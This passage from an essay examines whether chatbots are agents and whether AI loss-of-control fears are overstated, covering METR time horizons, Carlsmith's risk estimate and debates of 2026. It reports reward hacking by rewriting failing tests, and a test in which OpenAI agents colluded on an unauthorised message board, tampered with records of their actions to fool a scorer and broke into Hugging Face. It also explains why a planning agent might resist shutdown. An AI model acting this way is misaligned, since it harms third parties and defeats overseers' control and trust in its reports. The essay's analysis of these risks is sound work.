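A system can prove new theorems and still do nothing until somebody types a request. The fourth premise in the case for dismissing superhuman AI is that chatbots are always this passive, and that because they have no goals and are not agents, nobody needs to worry about what they might try to do. Whether that is true depends on the sense of "agent", since people use the word in several.

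### Thermostats, chess engines and chatbots

In the weakest sense, an agent is anything whose output changes its environment in a way that affects what it receives next. A thermostat qualifies because it switches on the heating, which warms the room and raises its next reading. A chatbot answering a single question hardly qualifies, because it receives nothing back from its environment before it finishes.

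A more demanding sense of "agent" requires planning, which means taking an early step because of what it makes possible later. Thermostats don't plan, but a chess engine does when it gives up a bishop to force checkmate six moves later. Even a single answer from a chatbot can involve a little planning, as when Claude chose the rhyme "rabbit" before writing the line that led to it.

The philosopher Daniel Dennett proposed that a system has beliefs and goals if we predict its behaviour best by assuming that it has them, whatever it is made of. Saying that a thermostat wants the room to be at 20 degrees adds almost nothing to a description of its switch. The assumption is very useful for a chess engine, because nobody can work through millions of positions by hand, but anyone who assumes that the engine wants to win can predict that it will take an undefended queen.

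A coding agent, meaning a language model that can edit files and run programs, also passes Dennett's test. If a program needs a piece of software that won't install, the agent may try an older version and, if that fails too, write a replacement. By assuming that the agent wants the program to work, we can predict that it will look for another route whichever one we block. We couldn't predict this by assuming only that it writes likely commands.

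An agent in the strongest sense has lasting goals of its own. It keeps them from one job to the next, without anyone setting them for each job, and may pursue them against its instructions. A chess engine is not an agent in this sense, since it doesn't try to arrange more games.

| | Acts on an environment | Plans over many steps | Has goals in Dennett's sense | Has lasting goals of its own |
|---|---|---|---|---|
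| Thermostat | Yes | No | Barely | No |
| Chess engine | Yes, on the board | Yes | Yes, during a game | No |
| Chatbot answering one question | Hardly | A little | Yes, for one answer | No clear evidence |
| Coding agent working for a day | Yes | Yes | Yes, for the job | No clear evidence |

People who say that AI has no goals have a strong case if they mean lasting goals of its own. But a chess engine has no such goals either, and it still chooses moves that help it win.

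### How a predictor becomes a policy

In reinforcement learning, a policy is a rule that assigns a probability to each possible action in each situation. A language model becomes a policy when it is used in a tool loop, where an ordinary program carries out the commands the model writes and adds the results to its text. Suppose a user wants to fix a calendar app that shows the wrong date. The model first writes a command to run the app's tests, and the program adds the result, which is that 2 of the 40 failed. With that result in its text, the model assigns a much higher probability than before to a command that opens the faulty file.

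If h is all the text so far and a command a consists of the tokens a₁ to aₙ, the chain rule gives the probability of the command:

π(a | h) = p(a₁ | h) × p(a₂ | h, a₁) × … × p(aₙ | h, a₁, …, aₙ₋₁)

The policy on the left side of the equation is the same thing as the next-token prediction on the right, so the fact that a system only predicts tokens doesn't show that it can't be choosing actions. Lin rejects talk of "emergent agents" but accepts that such a loop can work as a decision-making controller.

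The model can follow a plan without a separate memory because it can write the plan into the text and reread it at every later step.

A base model in this loop would tend to issue the commands a person would probably have typed. Reinforcement learning changes which commands are likely by rewarding whatever passes the check. Suppose a model tries to repair the calendar app in 90% of its attempts and succeeds in half of those. In the other 10%, it rewrites the failing tests so that they always pass. If the reward is 1 for passing and 0 for failing, the average reward is 0.55. Attempted repairs average 0.5, slightly below that, and tampering always gets 1, well above it. Training will make tampering more common, although nobody asked for it and the model had no prior goal of cheating.

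A critic can reply that the agent here is the whole system, not the language model. Margaret Mitchell's distinction between models and the larger products built around them supports this. The reply seems right, but it doesn't make anyone safer, because companies deploy the whole system.

### Characters, roles and flocks

The pseudonymous researcher Janus argued in the 2022 essay *Simulators* that a model like GPT resembles a set of physical laws and is neither an agent nor a tool. Physics produces people with many different aims but has none itself, and a base model can continue the words of a saint or a swindler without sharing their aims. Any goals belong to the characters it simulates, which Janus calls simulacra.

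Murray Shanahan, Kyle McDonell and Laria Reynolds developed a related view in *Role play with large language models* (2023). They describe a chatbot playing twenty questions, which says it has thought of an object and answers yes or no to each question. If the user regenerates its final answer, it may name a different object that also fits the earlier answers. The chatbot had only been playing the part of someone with one object in mind throughout, as an honest human player would have.

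Both views are good reasons to distrust what a chatbot says about its own wishes. A chatbot that says it dreads being switched off may only be playing a character from science fiction. But if the chatbot has access to real tools, acting out a goal can do as much damage as having one. Shanahan and colleagues point out that someone tricked into sending money to a real account will take little comfort in learning that the chatbot was playing a role.

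The difference between playing a role and having a goal does matter when people try to correct the system. A new instruction may be enough to end a role, while a system with its own goal might keep pursuing it under the new instruction, or hide the goal. But something in the text can also start a role by accident. The views of Janus and Shanahan fit base models best. Post-training makes one character appear in nearly every conversation, and a role that the system almost never drops is hard to tell apart from a disposition.

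Eryk Salvaggio, who defends the description of language models as "stochastic parrots", sees danger in how they interact. *Stochastic Flocks and the Critical Problem of 'Useful' AI* (Salvaggio, 2026) describes agentic systems as a "stochastic flock", many parrots whose outputs feed into one another. It compares them to high-frequency trading programs, which can disrupt a market without intending to. In one example, a town's AI-written scheduler sends requests for rubbish collection to a spreadsheet that it deletes every night. Rubbish piles up without anything in the system intending it, and it is hard to say who is to blame.

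In that essay, Salvaggio wrote that the parrot frame "holds" and extended it. *On Flocks*, a later post in the Cybernetic Forests newsletter, moves away from using the image for agentic systems, partly because people stop listening when they hear it and partly because of Mitchell's article. Salvaggio still agrees with the original paper. The post accepts that these systems write working code, but argues that serious criticism of them never depended on their being useless.

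Someone can deny that there is a mind anywhere in the system and still expect it to do harm, as Salvaggio does. The word "flock" may not fit agents that divide up work and follow a plan.

### How long a task an agent can finish

An agent that loses track of its task after ten minutes can't carry out a complicated plan. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures how far agents have got beyond this. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. Skilled professionals attempt a set of tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and METR records how long they take. It then runs an AI agent six times on each task and fits a curve that relates the agent's chance of success to the human time:

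P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)ᵇ)

Here t is the time a human expert needs for the task, and b controls how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance of success is one half, so h is called the 50% time horizon.

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), which introduced the measure, found that 80% horizons were roughly five times shorter than 50% horizons. That means b is about 0.86. On this curve, an agent with a 50% horizon of ten hours succeeds on 80% of two-hour tasks and 20% of fifty-hour ones. If we extend the curve to 99% reliability, the agent's horizon is about three minutes. METR doesn't report that figure, because measuring it accurately would take many more very short tasks.

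The horizon measures the difficulty of tasks, not the time an agent can work alone. Agents are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. An agent's success rate can also vary widely among tasks that take people about the same time. GPT-5, for example, had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. Among tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

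Horizons have grown exponentially. The 2025 paper found that they had doubled about every seven months since 2019, while Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises an article in MIT Technology Review, gives a doubling time of four months. In May 2026, when METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, it warned that its tasks could not give reliable measurements above 16 hours, or about two working days, which was too low a limit for the best agents. In November, METR's next update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), used much longer and more open-ended tasks, and the exponential growth continued.

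The trend is more trustworthy than any single estimate in hours. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty in how long people take on the tasks. The doubling time never changed by as much as 10%, but a systematic error in the human times could make the horizons 2.3 times longer or shorter. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) also reports that correcting one mistake in the analysis lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20%.

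The same multiple of task length can add different amounts of difficulty. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, examined 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that difficulty hardly rises as task length goes from 2 to 30 minutes. Extending an AI system's time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, so some of the early growth in time horizons was less impressive than it looked.

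A bigger concern is that METR's tasks are tidier than most work. They have clear instructions, and a program can usually check the results. The November update included some exceptions. When models designed new AI evaluations, METR's staff judged none of the evaluations useful, and models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares the trend with records of how staff at OpenAI and Google use AI. Naam converts scores on a different index of benchmarks to estimate that the best models had an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours on September 1. The companies' own figures for real work were about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 at Google, or 133 and 177 times shorter. Comparing the same models is fairer and reduces the gaps to 33 and 41 times, which are still large.

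Naam's 26.7 hours is a conversion, not a METR measurement, and it lies well beyond the range that METR trusted in May. But METR warns that agents do worse on messy tasks, so the direction of the result is believable. An agent that reliably handles only short pieces of ordinary office work will not be running a company soon. It could still be dangerous at tasks with a clear test of success, such as breaking into computers.

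### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents in a test of its models' hacking skills called ExploitGym. Each agent was supposed to work alone, but hundreds of them worked together and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

OpenAI let three outside researchers, two from METR and one from Redwood Research, examine the agents' messages and reasoning. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found that the trouble began with tasks that flaws in the test had made impossible. Some agents with these tasks looked for ways to cheat, discovered other agents running nearby, and set up a message board without OpenAI's authorisation. By July 13, about 1,200 agents had used the board to exchange more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 took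 part in the attack.

The agents' main motive seems to have been to learn how the test was scored. Within hours, they had found a way to produce correct answers without doing the tasks. But after reading a paper about the test, they concluded that the scorer would also check how they had obtained their answers. They hoped that data held by Hugging Face would reveal how the scorer worked, so that they could trick it. Finding genuine solutions mattered less to them because many were already confident that their tasks were impossible.

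The agents were wrong about the scorer. OpenAI had never set up the check they were trying to evade, and the answers they already had would have passed. The episode is therefore a good example of goals and beliefs in Dennett's sense. Anyone who knew only the facts about the scorer would have expected the agents to submit their answers and stop. To predict the days of work that followed, you have to assume that they wanted a passing score and believed the check existed.

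The agents also organised themselves. One coordinated much of the cheating research and sent about a tenth of all work assignments on the board while it was active. Of 30 agents the investigators picked at random, 9 had received work that traced back to it. Some agents ran experiments that would probably ruin their own chances of passing, because the results would help the others. Among 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack, more than 90% joined in. They did so even though agents recognised in their reasoning that the attack was unethical and outside their assignment.

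This surprised Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators. In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, Cotra recalls reading earlier reports that agents were "leaving notes" for each other. Cotra had assumed these were garbled descriptions of something routine, such as agents writing summaries for themselves or occasionally coming across one another's files.

The evidence for more sinister motives is weak. In a summary of the full investigation, Greenblatt (2026) reports that agents tampered with records of their own actions, but that they were targeting the automatic scorer and rarely seemed to be trying to deceive people. The agents were also less competent than the scale of the operation suggests. They were looking for a general way to fool the scorer but had not found one by July 13.

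The investigation also has limits. Wijk and colleagues had to delegate much of the analysis to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable, because the records were so long. The investigation did not cover how the behaviour arose in training or whether the agents being investigated would have done something worse in other circumstances.

The findings don't depend on the agents having lasting goals of their own, because the task gave them the goal of getting a passing score. But the project outlasted some of its members. The agent that founded the board passed its research on to a successor with a larger budget, and its messages stayed on the board for others to read. A goal can evidently persist in a shared text even if no single agent keeps it for long.

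### Whose failure it was

A sceptic can explain the events of July as careless engineering rather than the work of a rogue AI. On this reading, people built a system to break into computers, gave it impossible tasks, failed to isolate the copies from one another and did not monitor them. If so, calling the agents rebels only helps the company avoid blame.

Much of the record supports this. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* says that the model mainly responsible was an internal prototype that OpenAI did not intend to release, and concedes that existing safeguards failed. According to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI did not know that its agents were attacking Hugging Face. OpenAI has since disclosed that agents had been using unauthorised message boards in training since May, two months before the attack. California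 is suing OpenAI, arguing that the attack was foreseeable.

The sceptic is right that the people who ran the test were responsible. They could have prevented the attack, and the systems can't be sued or fined. But that doesn't support the premise that chatbots aren't agents. If a zoo leaves a gate open and a tiger gets out, the keepers are at fault, but the tiger still walked out by itself. OpenAI needed to isolate these systems because they could act, and could use a connection in ways nobody had intended.

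The two readings differ more over what to do next. If careless engineering was the whole problem, better engineering should solve it. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that researchers doubt this, and expect similar incidents as agents become more capable unless developers do more than tighten security. Even if OpenAI removes the impossible tasks from its test, agents will still get them in ordinary work, where people often ask for things that can't be done.

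## What the feared catastrophe requires, and what the next-token point leaves untouched

The warnings about superhuman AI concern something much worse than the agents' break-in at Hugging Face, which killed nobody. People who call those warnings overstated may mean that the stated probability is too high, the stated date is too early, or the subject gets too much public attention. Someone can hold any of these opinions without the others. You might think AI has a one-in-ten chance of ending human control this century and still find it absurd to expect that by 2030. Or you might think the chance is tiny and still want governments to prepare, as people insure houses that will probably never burn down.

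How much attention the subject deserves is a political question. The probability and date of the catastrophe depend on what would have to happen for it to occur. Whether the fifth premise in the case for dismissing superhuman AI is true, that neither chatbots nor their successors will cause the catastrophe, also depends on this.

### How people could lose control

Joseph Carlsmith, then at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, gives one of the most careful versions of the argument in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021). He asks how likely it is that AI systems will permanently take power from humanity by 2070. He considers systems with three properties. They outperform the best people at some tasks that bring power, such as scientific research, hacking or persuasion. They make and carry out plans in pursuit of objectives. And they understand the world well enough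 to see what they would gain from having more power over people.

Carlsmith splits the argument into six premises and gives each a probability on the assumption that the earlier ones are true. Multiplying them gives the running total:

| Premise (by 2070) | Probability | Running total | Does next-token prediction bear on it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| People can build such systems at an affordable cost | 65% | 65% | Yes, if it limits ability or agency |
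| They have strong incentives to do so | 80% | 52% | No |
| Systems that won't seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than ones that will but still look attractive to use | 40% | 21% | A little |
| Some systems in use seek power and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% | No |
| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% | No |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe, which destroys most of humanity's long-term potential | 95% | 5.1% | No |

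A trillion dollars is about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina. Carlsmith raised the overall estimate to more than 10% in May 2022, without revising the separate figures, and asks readers not to put too much trust in any of the numbers. The original total ranges from about 1% with optimistic inputs to about 40% with pessimistic ones.

Money, computers and freedom from interruption help with almost any job, so an agent that plans well has a reason to acquire them. It also has a reason to stop people switching it off, since it can't finish the job once it is off. The argument therefore doesn't require a machine that hates people or loves power. Carlsmith contrasts a power-seeking agent with a nuclear accident, where the contamination is hard to clean up but doesn't work against the people cleaning it up. A system that doesn't seek power can still do a lot of harm, but people have a much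 better chance of noticing and containing it.

A more popular version of the argument compares us to chimpanzees, whose fate humans control because humans are cleverer. Carlsmith finds this suggestive "but far from airtight". Chimpanzees are much cleverer than mice but have never controlled what happens to them. Chimpanzees also had no say in how humans evolved, whereas people decide how to design and train AI.

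Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares are far more confident. Their 2025 book argues that losing control is the default outcome of building superhuman AI, according to AI Frontiers' *Summary of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”* (2025). In Carlsmith's terms, that means raising the last four probabilities close to 100%, which increases the total from 5% to 52% if the first two stay the same. The increase comes entirely from disagreement about whether people can make such systems safe and whether they can stop the ones that aren't. Kraus (2025) reviews the book in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions* and considers the questions its argument depends on still open.

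Yudkowsky has criticised arguments with many stages because they can make the total probability artificially low. People hesitate to call any single step almost certain, so every extra step lowers the total. Carlsmith merged the six premises into three and again got about 5%, but he admits that this is a weak check because he was already used to thinking in six.

### What the next-token point can change

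Next-token prediction bears mainly on the premise that people can build such systems. If a token predictor could never surpass people or pursue a goal, it could not have the properties that Carlsmith describes. The mathematical proofs and the behaviour of agents in 2026 are strong evidence against both limits. Even if we ignore that evidence, cutting the probability of the premise from 65% to 10% greatly reduces the total, to 0.8%. But to justify that cut, a sceptic has to be confident about every kind of AI that anyone might build by 2070, including kinds that don't predict tokens.

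Carlsmith was writing when GPT-3 was one of the most advanced language models, and conceded much of what dismissive critics say. In Carlsmith's view, the systems of 2021 either didn't plan or didn't understand their strategic position. A GPT-3-like model that writes an excellent business plan on request wouldn't count as an agent, because it isn't using the plan to achieve anything. Carlsmith left open whether such a model might do some planning as it writes, since its output alone couldn't settle the question. The estimate was still 5%, because the argument was about systems that nobody had built yet and didn't depend on whether GPT-3 only predicted words.

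More recent warnings also concern the successors of today's chatbots. Jacob Coxon, whose resignation from Anthropic set off a huge public argument in September 2026, wrote about what "will soon be superhuman systems" (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026).

The same arithmetic limits how much recent progress can strengthen the case for alarm. If the results of 2026 persuade you that dangerous systems are certain to become possible, you can raise the first probability from 65% to 100%, which raises Carlsmith's original total from 5% to 8%. That is a serious risk, but reaching Yudkowsky's position depends mostly on other arguments.

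### Whether progress will stop short

A sceptic who accepts that the warnings are about future systems should explain why progress will stop before those systems become dangerous, and anyone who is alarmed should explain why it won't. The psychologist Steven Pinker and Scott Alexander argued about this publicly in autumn 2026.

*An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI* (Alexander, 2026) quotes Pinker's objection to treating intelligence as a single quantity that runs from animals through dull and clever people to an all-knowing machine. Pinker argues that any intelligent system is good at some problems and bad at others, and can learn about the world only by observation and experiment.

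Alexander replies that GPT-6 is more intelligent than GPT-3 in the ordinary sense of the word, and that GPT-9 will be more intelligent still. He argues that progress will level off eventually, but that nobody has a good argument that it will level off just below human ability. He also recalls a 2022 debate about models that failed to count the trophies on a table after somebody put two there and added another. Pinker guessed that larger models would not overcome such failures, but GPT-4 did.

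Alexander has the stronger argument about the history. But if nobody knows where progress will level off, it could be well above human ability or somewhat below it in many fields, so the lack of an argument for a ceiling should leave us uncertain rather than confident that AI will pass us. Pinker's point about experiments is stronger than those forecasts. Even a brilliant machine would have to wait for cells to grow, as biologists do. This could slow a system down a great deal in medicine or weapons research. It would matter less in hacking, where a program can try something and see the result at once.

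Alexander has put the probability that AI will wipe out humanity at between one in five and one in three. Pinker (2026), in *Will We All Go Together When We Go?*, discusses this estimate alongside *AI 2027*, a scenario that Alexander helped to write in 2025. In one of its endings, a superintelligent system brings about an age of plenty, then finds people in its way and kills most of them with biological weapons. Pinker remarks that 2027 is about six weeks away. However, that doesn't yet refute the scenario, which puts the killing in mid-2030. 2027 was its authors' single most likely year when they published, and their median dates were later.

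Some sceptics rest their case on next-token prediction. Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real—and what should we do about them?* (July 2025) reported that many researchers doubted that a method based on next-word prediction would lead to general intelligence. It cited a survey in which 76% of 475 AI researchers said that scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to do so. The survey question covered only scaling up. A researcher who thinks that AI needs a new idea may well expect someone to find one, and developers have since added a great deal of reinforcement learning to next-word training.

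The Brookings article also said there was "not a shred of evidence" that AI agents were close to doing AI research even as well as an ordinary technician. METR's November 2026 results show that this claim is out of date.

Yet the same article accepts most of the argument about losing control. It calls AI models tools that do nothing unless people tell them to, but explains that a tool can follow instructions in a way nobody wanted. For example, developers trained a program to collect points in a boat-racing game, expecting it to try to win, but it went round in circles collecting points and never finished the race. The article concludes that building generally intelligent systems would be extremely risky until researchers make progress on this problem, but that there is plenty of time. It therefore disagrees with the warnings mostly about timing. Newport, in *Superintelligence is a Fairy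 Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm*, goes further and denies that Anthropic or OpenAI can build superintelligence at all.

Forecasters have given dates for something close to a generally superhuman system. In *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026), the Forecasting Research Institute asked when AI would outperform 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. Assuming this happens before 2100, the median forecast was 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters, people with excellent records of predicting events.

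These dates suggest that talk of extinction by 2030 is premature, but they don't settle the question. The milestone requires AI to outperform strong professionals in *every* such occupation. A system could meet Carlsmith's condition years earlier by surpassing the best people at hacking and persuasion, even if it still taught school poorly. But the 90th percentile is well below the best people in a field, so a generally superhuman system might come later than the milestone. The panel also answered in April and May, before the year's most striking mathematical results. Even 2047 is within the lifetime of most people now living.

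### Whether people can keep control

If dangerous systems become possible, the next issue is alignment, the attempt to make an AI system pursue what its developers intend. Training on human text may help a little, because millions of pages about kindness, fraud and murder probably give a model more information about what people value than a chess engine has. But knowing what people value is different from acting on it. Carlsmith gives the example of a machine built to lose at chess. Making it more intelligent won't make it play to win, even if it comes to understand exactly what people mean by "good".

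Current alignment methods are unreliable. In *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026), Jack Lindsey of Anthropic wrote that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This supports Carlsmith's premise that safe systems are much harder to build than ones that merely look safe. A company could see a model behave well in the situations its training covered and learn little about how it behaves in others.

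Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”* that executives at OpenAI and Anthropic say more powerful models seem to follow users' intentions better most of the time, although the consequences can be worse when they don't. That is compatible with what Lindsey describes. A model that behaves well 99.9% of the time is an improvement on one that manages 99%, but if it is also capable of seizing a power grid, its behaviour in the remaining 0.1% matters more than its average behaviour.

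Carlsmith doubts that failures would automatically grow into disaster. Early failures would alarm people, who could respond with product recalls, laws and treaties. People have shown restraint before, as with human cloning. Carlsmith also lists ways this response could fail. AI might improve too quickly for people to learn from the early failures. Cautious developers might lose business to reckless ones. And a system with long-term aims might behave well only until it was strong enough to pursue those aims openly.

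Events after the July break-in partly supported both expectations. According to Nolan, OpenAI and Anthropic took steps to pause training while they investigated their models' unauthorised actions. But OpenAI told reporters that on August 28 it had begun training a model significantly more powerful than GPT-6 Astra.

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor have made the most developed case that people will stay in control. In *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, they argue that AI will take decades to transform economies and societies. Inventing a method, building it into useful products and getting organisations to adopt them are separate processes, each with its own pace. They expect people and organisations to keep most of the control over AI, and supervising it to become a growing part of many jobs. They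 consider superintelligence, as usually described, incoherent.

Their view doesn't depend on how chatbots generate text, or on any particular model being weak. When OpenAI's GPT-5 disappointed many people in 2025, some of them adopted the essay's view. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, which Narayanan and Kapoor published that September, said these new supporters may have misunderstood the essay, since one disappointing product is little evidence about the long run.

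The AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, disagrees with nearly all of this. Its *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* disputes the claims that advanced AI will spread slowly, that its progress has strict speed limits, and that people can control AI systems adequately without aligning them.

Slow adoption is a good reason to expect AI to affect jobs and the economy gradually. It is a weaker defence against losing control of AI, because a system can do harm before anyone adopts it, for example by escaping from its developer's computers. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were in testing at the time. Slow adoption would still limit the damage from an escaped system, because AI would be running fewer banks and power stations.

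After the break-in, Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) published *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*, which presents their view as a middle ground between people who work on cybersecurity and people who work on AI safety. They still see AI as a normal technology, but they now apply that idea to losses of control that have actually happened, including an attack by OpenAI's agents on a software repository.

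### The dispute of September 2026

On September 8, 2026, Jacob Coxon, who had spent three years researching pretraining at OpenAI and then Anthropic, announced on X that he had resigned from Anthropic. He wrote that AI developers sincerely think their technology "could kill us all by the end of the decade". The post had more than 150 million views within two days. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was right about what they believed. He put the probability of AI killing all humans within the next decade at more than 10%, and added that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence.

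Hubinger's figure is similar to Carlsmith's revised estimate of more than 10%, but it is considerably more alarming, mainly because it covers a much shorter period. If the risk is spread evenly, 10% over ten years is about 1% a year, while 10% between 2022 and 2070 is about 0.2% a year. Hubinger's figure also refers to everyone dying, whereas Carlsmith's includes futures in which people survive but lose power.

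It is hard to believe that Coxon's warning was a form of advertising, as some people suspect of such warnings, because he told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that he had left two months before any of his shares in the company would have vested. But he could be sincere and still be wrong. Forlini (2026), in *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims AI could kill us all by 2030*, complained that Coxon offered no proof, named no project that companies should stop and proposed no law. The lack of proof is partly unavoidable, since nobody can produce documents about an event that hasn't happened. Coxon could, however, have described particular decisions at either company, which would have given regulators something to investigate.

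In *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems*, the science writer Philip Ball (2026) attacks the authority of the people giving the warnings. He accepts that Coxon and Hubinger are sincere but says that Hubinger's number seems "plucked out of thin air". When CNN asked Coxon how extinction might come about, Coxon pointed to the recent hacking by OpenAI's agents. Ball thinks any outsider could have told the same story. Ball also cites the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, who says operators could have switched the agents off at any time if they had been paying attention.

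In October, Ball asked in *We're all going to die, but not from AI* why journalists assume that people who build a technology know best where it will lead. Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel prize for work on neural networks, had told the BBC that Hubinger's estimate was "not unreasonable", and the interviewer could hardly reply. Ball is less concerned about the number than about an industry that has set the terms of the debate.

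Ball is right that knowing how to train a model doesn't make somebody an expert on war, disease or government. Carlsmith admits to a related bias, since most of the people Carlsmith discusses these risks with already worry about them. But insiders are better placed to judge whether their company knows how to make its systems safe than to estimate the chance of a catastrophe. Hubinger's statement that Anthropic has no plan for aligning superintelligence therefore deserves to be taken seriously, even if you doubt insiders' estimates of that chance.

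Rejecting Hubinger's number also doesn't justify a lower one. We have no past superintelligences from which to calculate a frequency, so any estimate, including one near zero, is a judgement. Carlsmith's estimate has the advantage of being broken into steps, so readers can see which one they disagree with.

Gary Marcus disputes the last step in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans* (2026). He doesn't believe that machines are trying to take over or will be soon, but he expects them to become superintelligent eventually. He argues that even a superintelligent machine that had a motive, and that people somehow failed to unplug, would still have to kill every human being, and that nobody has convincingly explained how it would. The best attempt he knows of is Yudkowsky and Soares's book, but he calls its account of the extinction itself "weak". He thinks the people who predict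 extinction underestimate humanity and know very little about how wars work.

One reply is that you can be sure a chess engine will beat you without being able to predict its moves. But you can be sure because engines have beaten people many times, on a small board with fixed rules, and no machine has ever fought humanity. There are also practical obstacles: people live on remote islands and in submarines, weapons take time to make, and plans go wrong. The *AI 2027* scenario describes the steps of one method, in which biological weapons silently infect almost everyone before a chemical spray triggers them, but it doesn't show that those steps would work.

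So Marcus has a strong case against confident predictions of extinction, but a weaker one against the broader fear, because AI could cause a catastrophe without killing everyone. Carlsmith points out that a system might gain much of its power peacefully, for instance by supplying goods and services that people came to depend on. Permanently losing control of governments and armies would be a disaster even if everyone survived. Marcus also complains that years of AI safety work have produced no proven solution to the central problem. That is a fair criticism of the researchers, but the lack of a solution also makes the warning harder to dismiss.

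Marcus says in his title that AI won't kill all humans by 2030. Someone who puts the risk at slightly over 10% by 2036 also thinks humanity will probably survive, so the two sides are closer on 2030 than the title suggests. They disagree about whether the risk is that high. None of the arguments Marcus and Ball make here depends on chatbots predicting the next token.

### Harm that needs no goals in the machine

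People can also use AI to cause a catastrophe deliberately. Carlsmith leaves this possibility out of the 5% estimate, so it is an additional risk. It requires a sufficiently capable tool, somebody who has access to it and wants to do great harm, and defences that fail. The AI system doesn't need to have goals or disobey its user. Next-token prediction is relevant only to how capable the tool can be.

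AI is already very good at finding weaknesses in software. By mid-November 2026, people had recorded more than 100,000 software flaws that year, over twice the total for 2025 (Clubic, *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025*, November 2026). The security firm VulnCheck attributes most of the increase to AI. Attackers exploit only about 1.4% of recorded flaws, and that share has hardly changed. This is only partly reassuring, because when the number of flaws doubles, so does the number exploited, from roughly 700 to 1,400.

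The increase isn't all bad, since somebody has to find a flaw before anybody can fix it, and defenders use AI too. A large number of break-ins is also not the kind of catastrophe the warnings describe. Most attackers want money or information and would gain little from a global catastrophe.

For misuse to cause mass death, an attack would have to set off something much larger. Marcus described one way this might happen (Taipei Times, 2023). People use AI to manipulate financial markets, their country wrongly blames Russia, and the dispute escalates into nuclear war. He considered such scenarios serious but said of extinction, "I don't know."

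Political leaders would have to make several terrible decisions for this to happen, so its probability depends at least as much on them as on the technology. The AI would only need to produce convincing fakes or effective attacks on request, so a model that had no aims of its own and did exactly what its user asked would serve the attackers well.

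## What the 2023 pause letter asked for, and what its critics said it ignored

The sixth premise in the case for dismissing superhuman AI is the political claim that measures such as the 2023 pause distract from problems regulators could act on. We can check much of this against the pause letter, which is about 600 words long.

### Six months and seven measures

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from technology, published the open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* on March 22, 2023, eight days after OpenAI released GPT-4. It mainly called on all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. It also said that outsiders should be able to verify the pause, and that governments should impose a moratorium if the labs did not quickly agree to stop. During the pause, labs and independent experts would write shared safety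 rules for advanced AI, and outside experts would audit those rules. The letter did not ask anyone to withdraw existing products or stop other AI research.

It also asked developers to work with policymakers on seven governance measures, as a minimum:

1. New regulatory authorities dedicated to AI.
2. Oversight and tracking of highly capable AI systems and of large pools of computing power.
3. Provenance and watermarking systems, which help people tell real material from synthetic and help trace leaked models.
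4. A system of auditing and certification.
5. Liability for harm that AI causes.
6. Public funding for technical research on AI safety.
7. Well-resourced institutions to cope with economic and political disruption, especially to democracy.

The signatories included the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, who had advised on the text, as well as Elon Musk, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak and the economist Daron Acemoglu. Gary Marcus, who now argues against predictions of extinction, signed too. The list had 27,565 names by early May 2023. Some early signatures were fake, including those of Yann LeCun and Xi Jinping, and the Institute began checking new ones.

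Some people signed the letter without believing that the end was near. For *Why They're Worried*, Struckman and Kupiec (2023) sent 143 emails asking early signatories why they had signed, and received 37 responses. Almost none of the respondents had much hope of a six-month pause, and a large majority did not share the letter's apocalyptic scenario. The computer scientist Moshe Vardi "disagreed with almost every line". Most wanted to get the attention of developers, regulators or the public. The sample is too small and self-selected to show what thousands of other signatories thought, but it is a good reason not to assume that they all held the same views.

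Those who did not expect a pause were right. Fortune's *Here are 5 reasons people are dunking on that call* (2023) quotes Tim Hwang, the head of a data company, who thought the letter's concerns were valid but that companies had too much money at stake to stop. At the end of May, the Future of Life Institute's *FLI on "A Statement on AI Risk" and Next Steps* (2023) reported "no hint of a pause, or even a slowdown".

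### The researchers whose paper it cited

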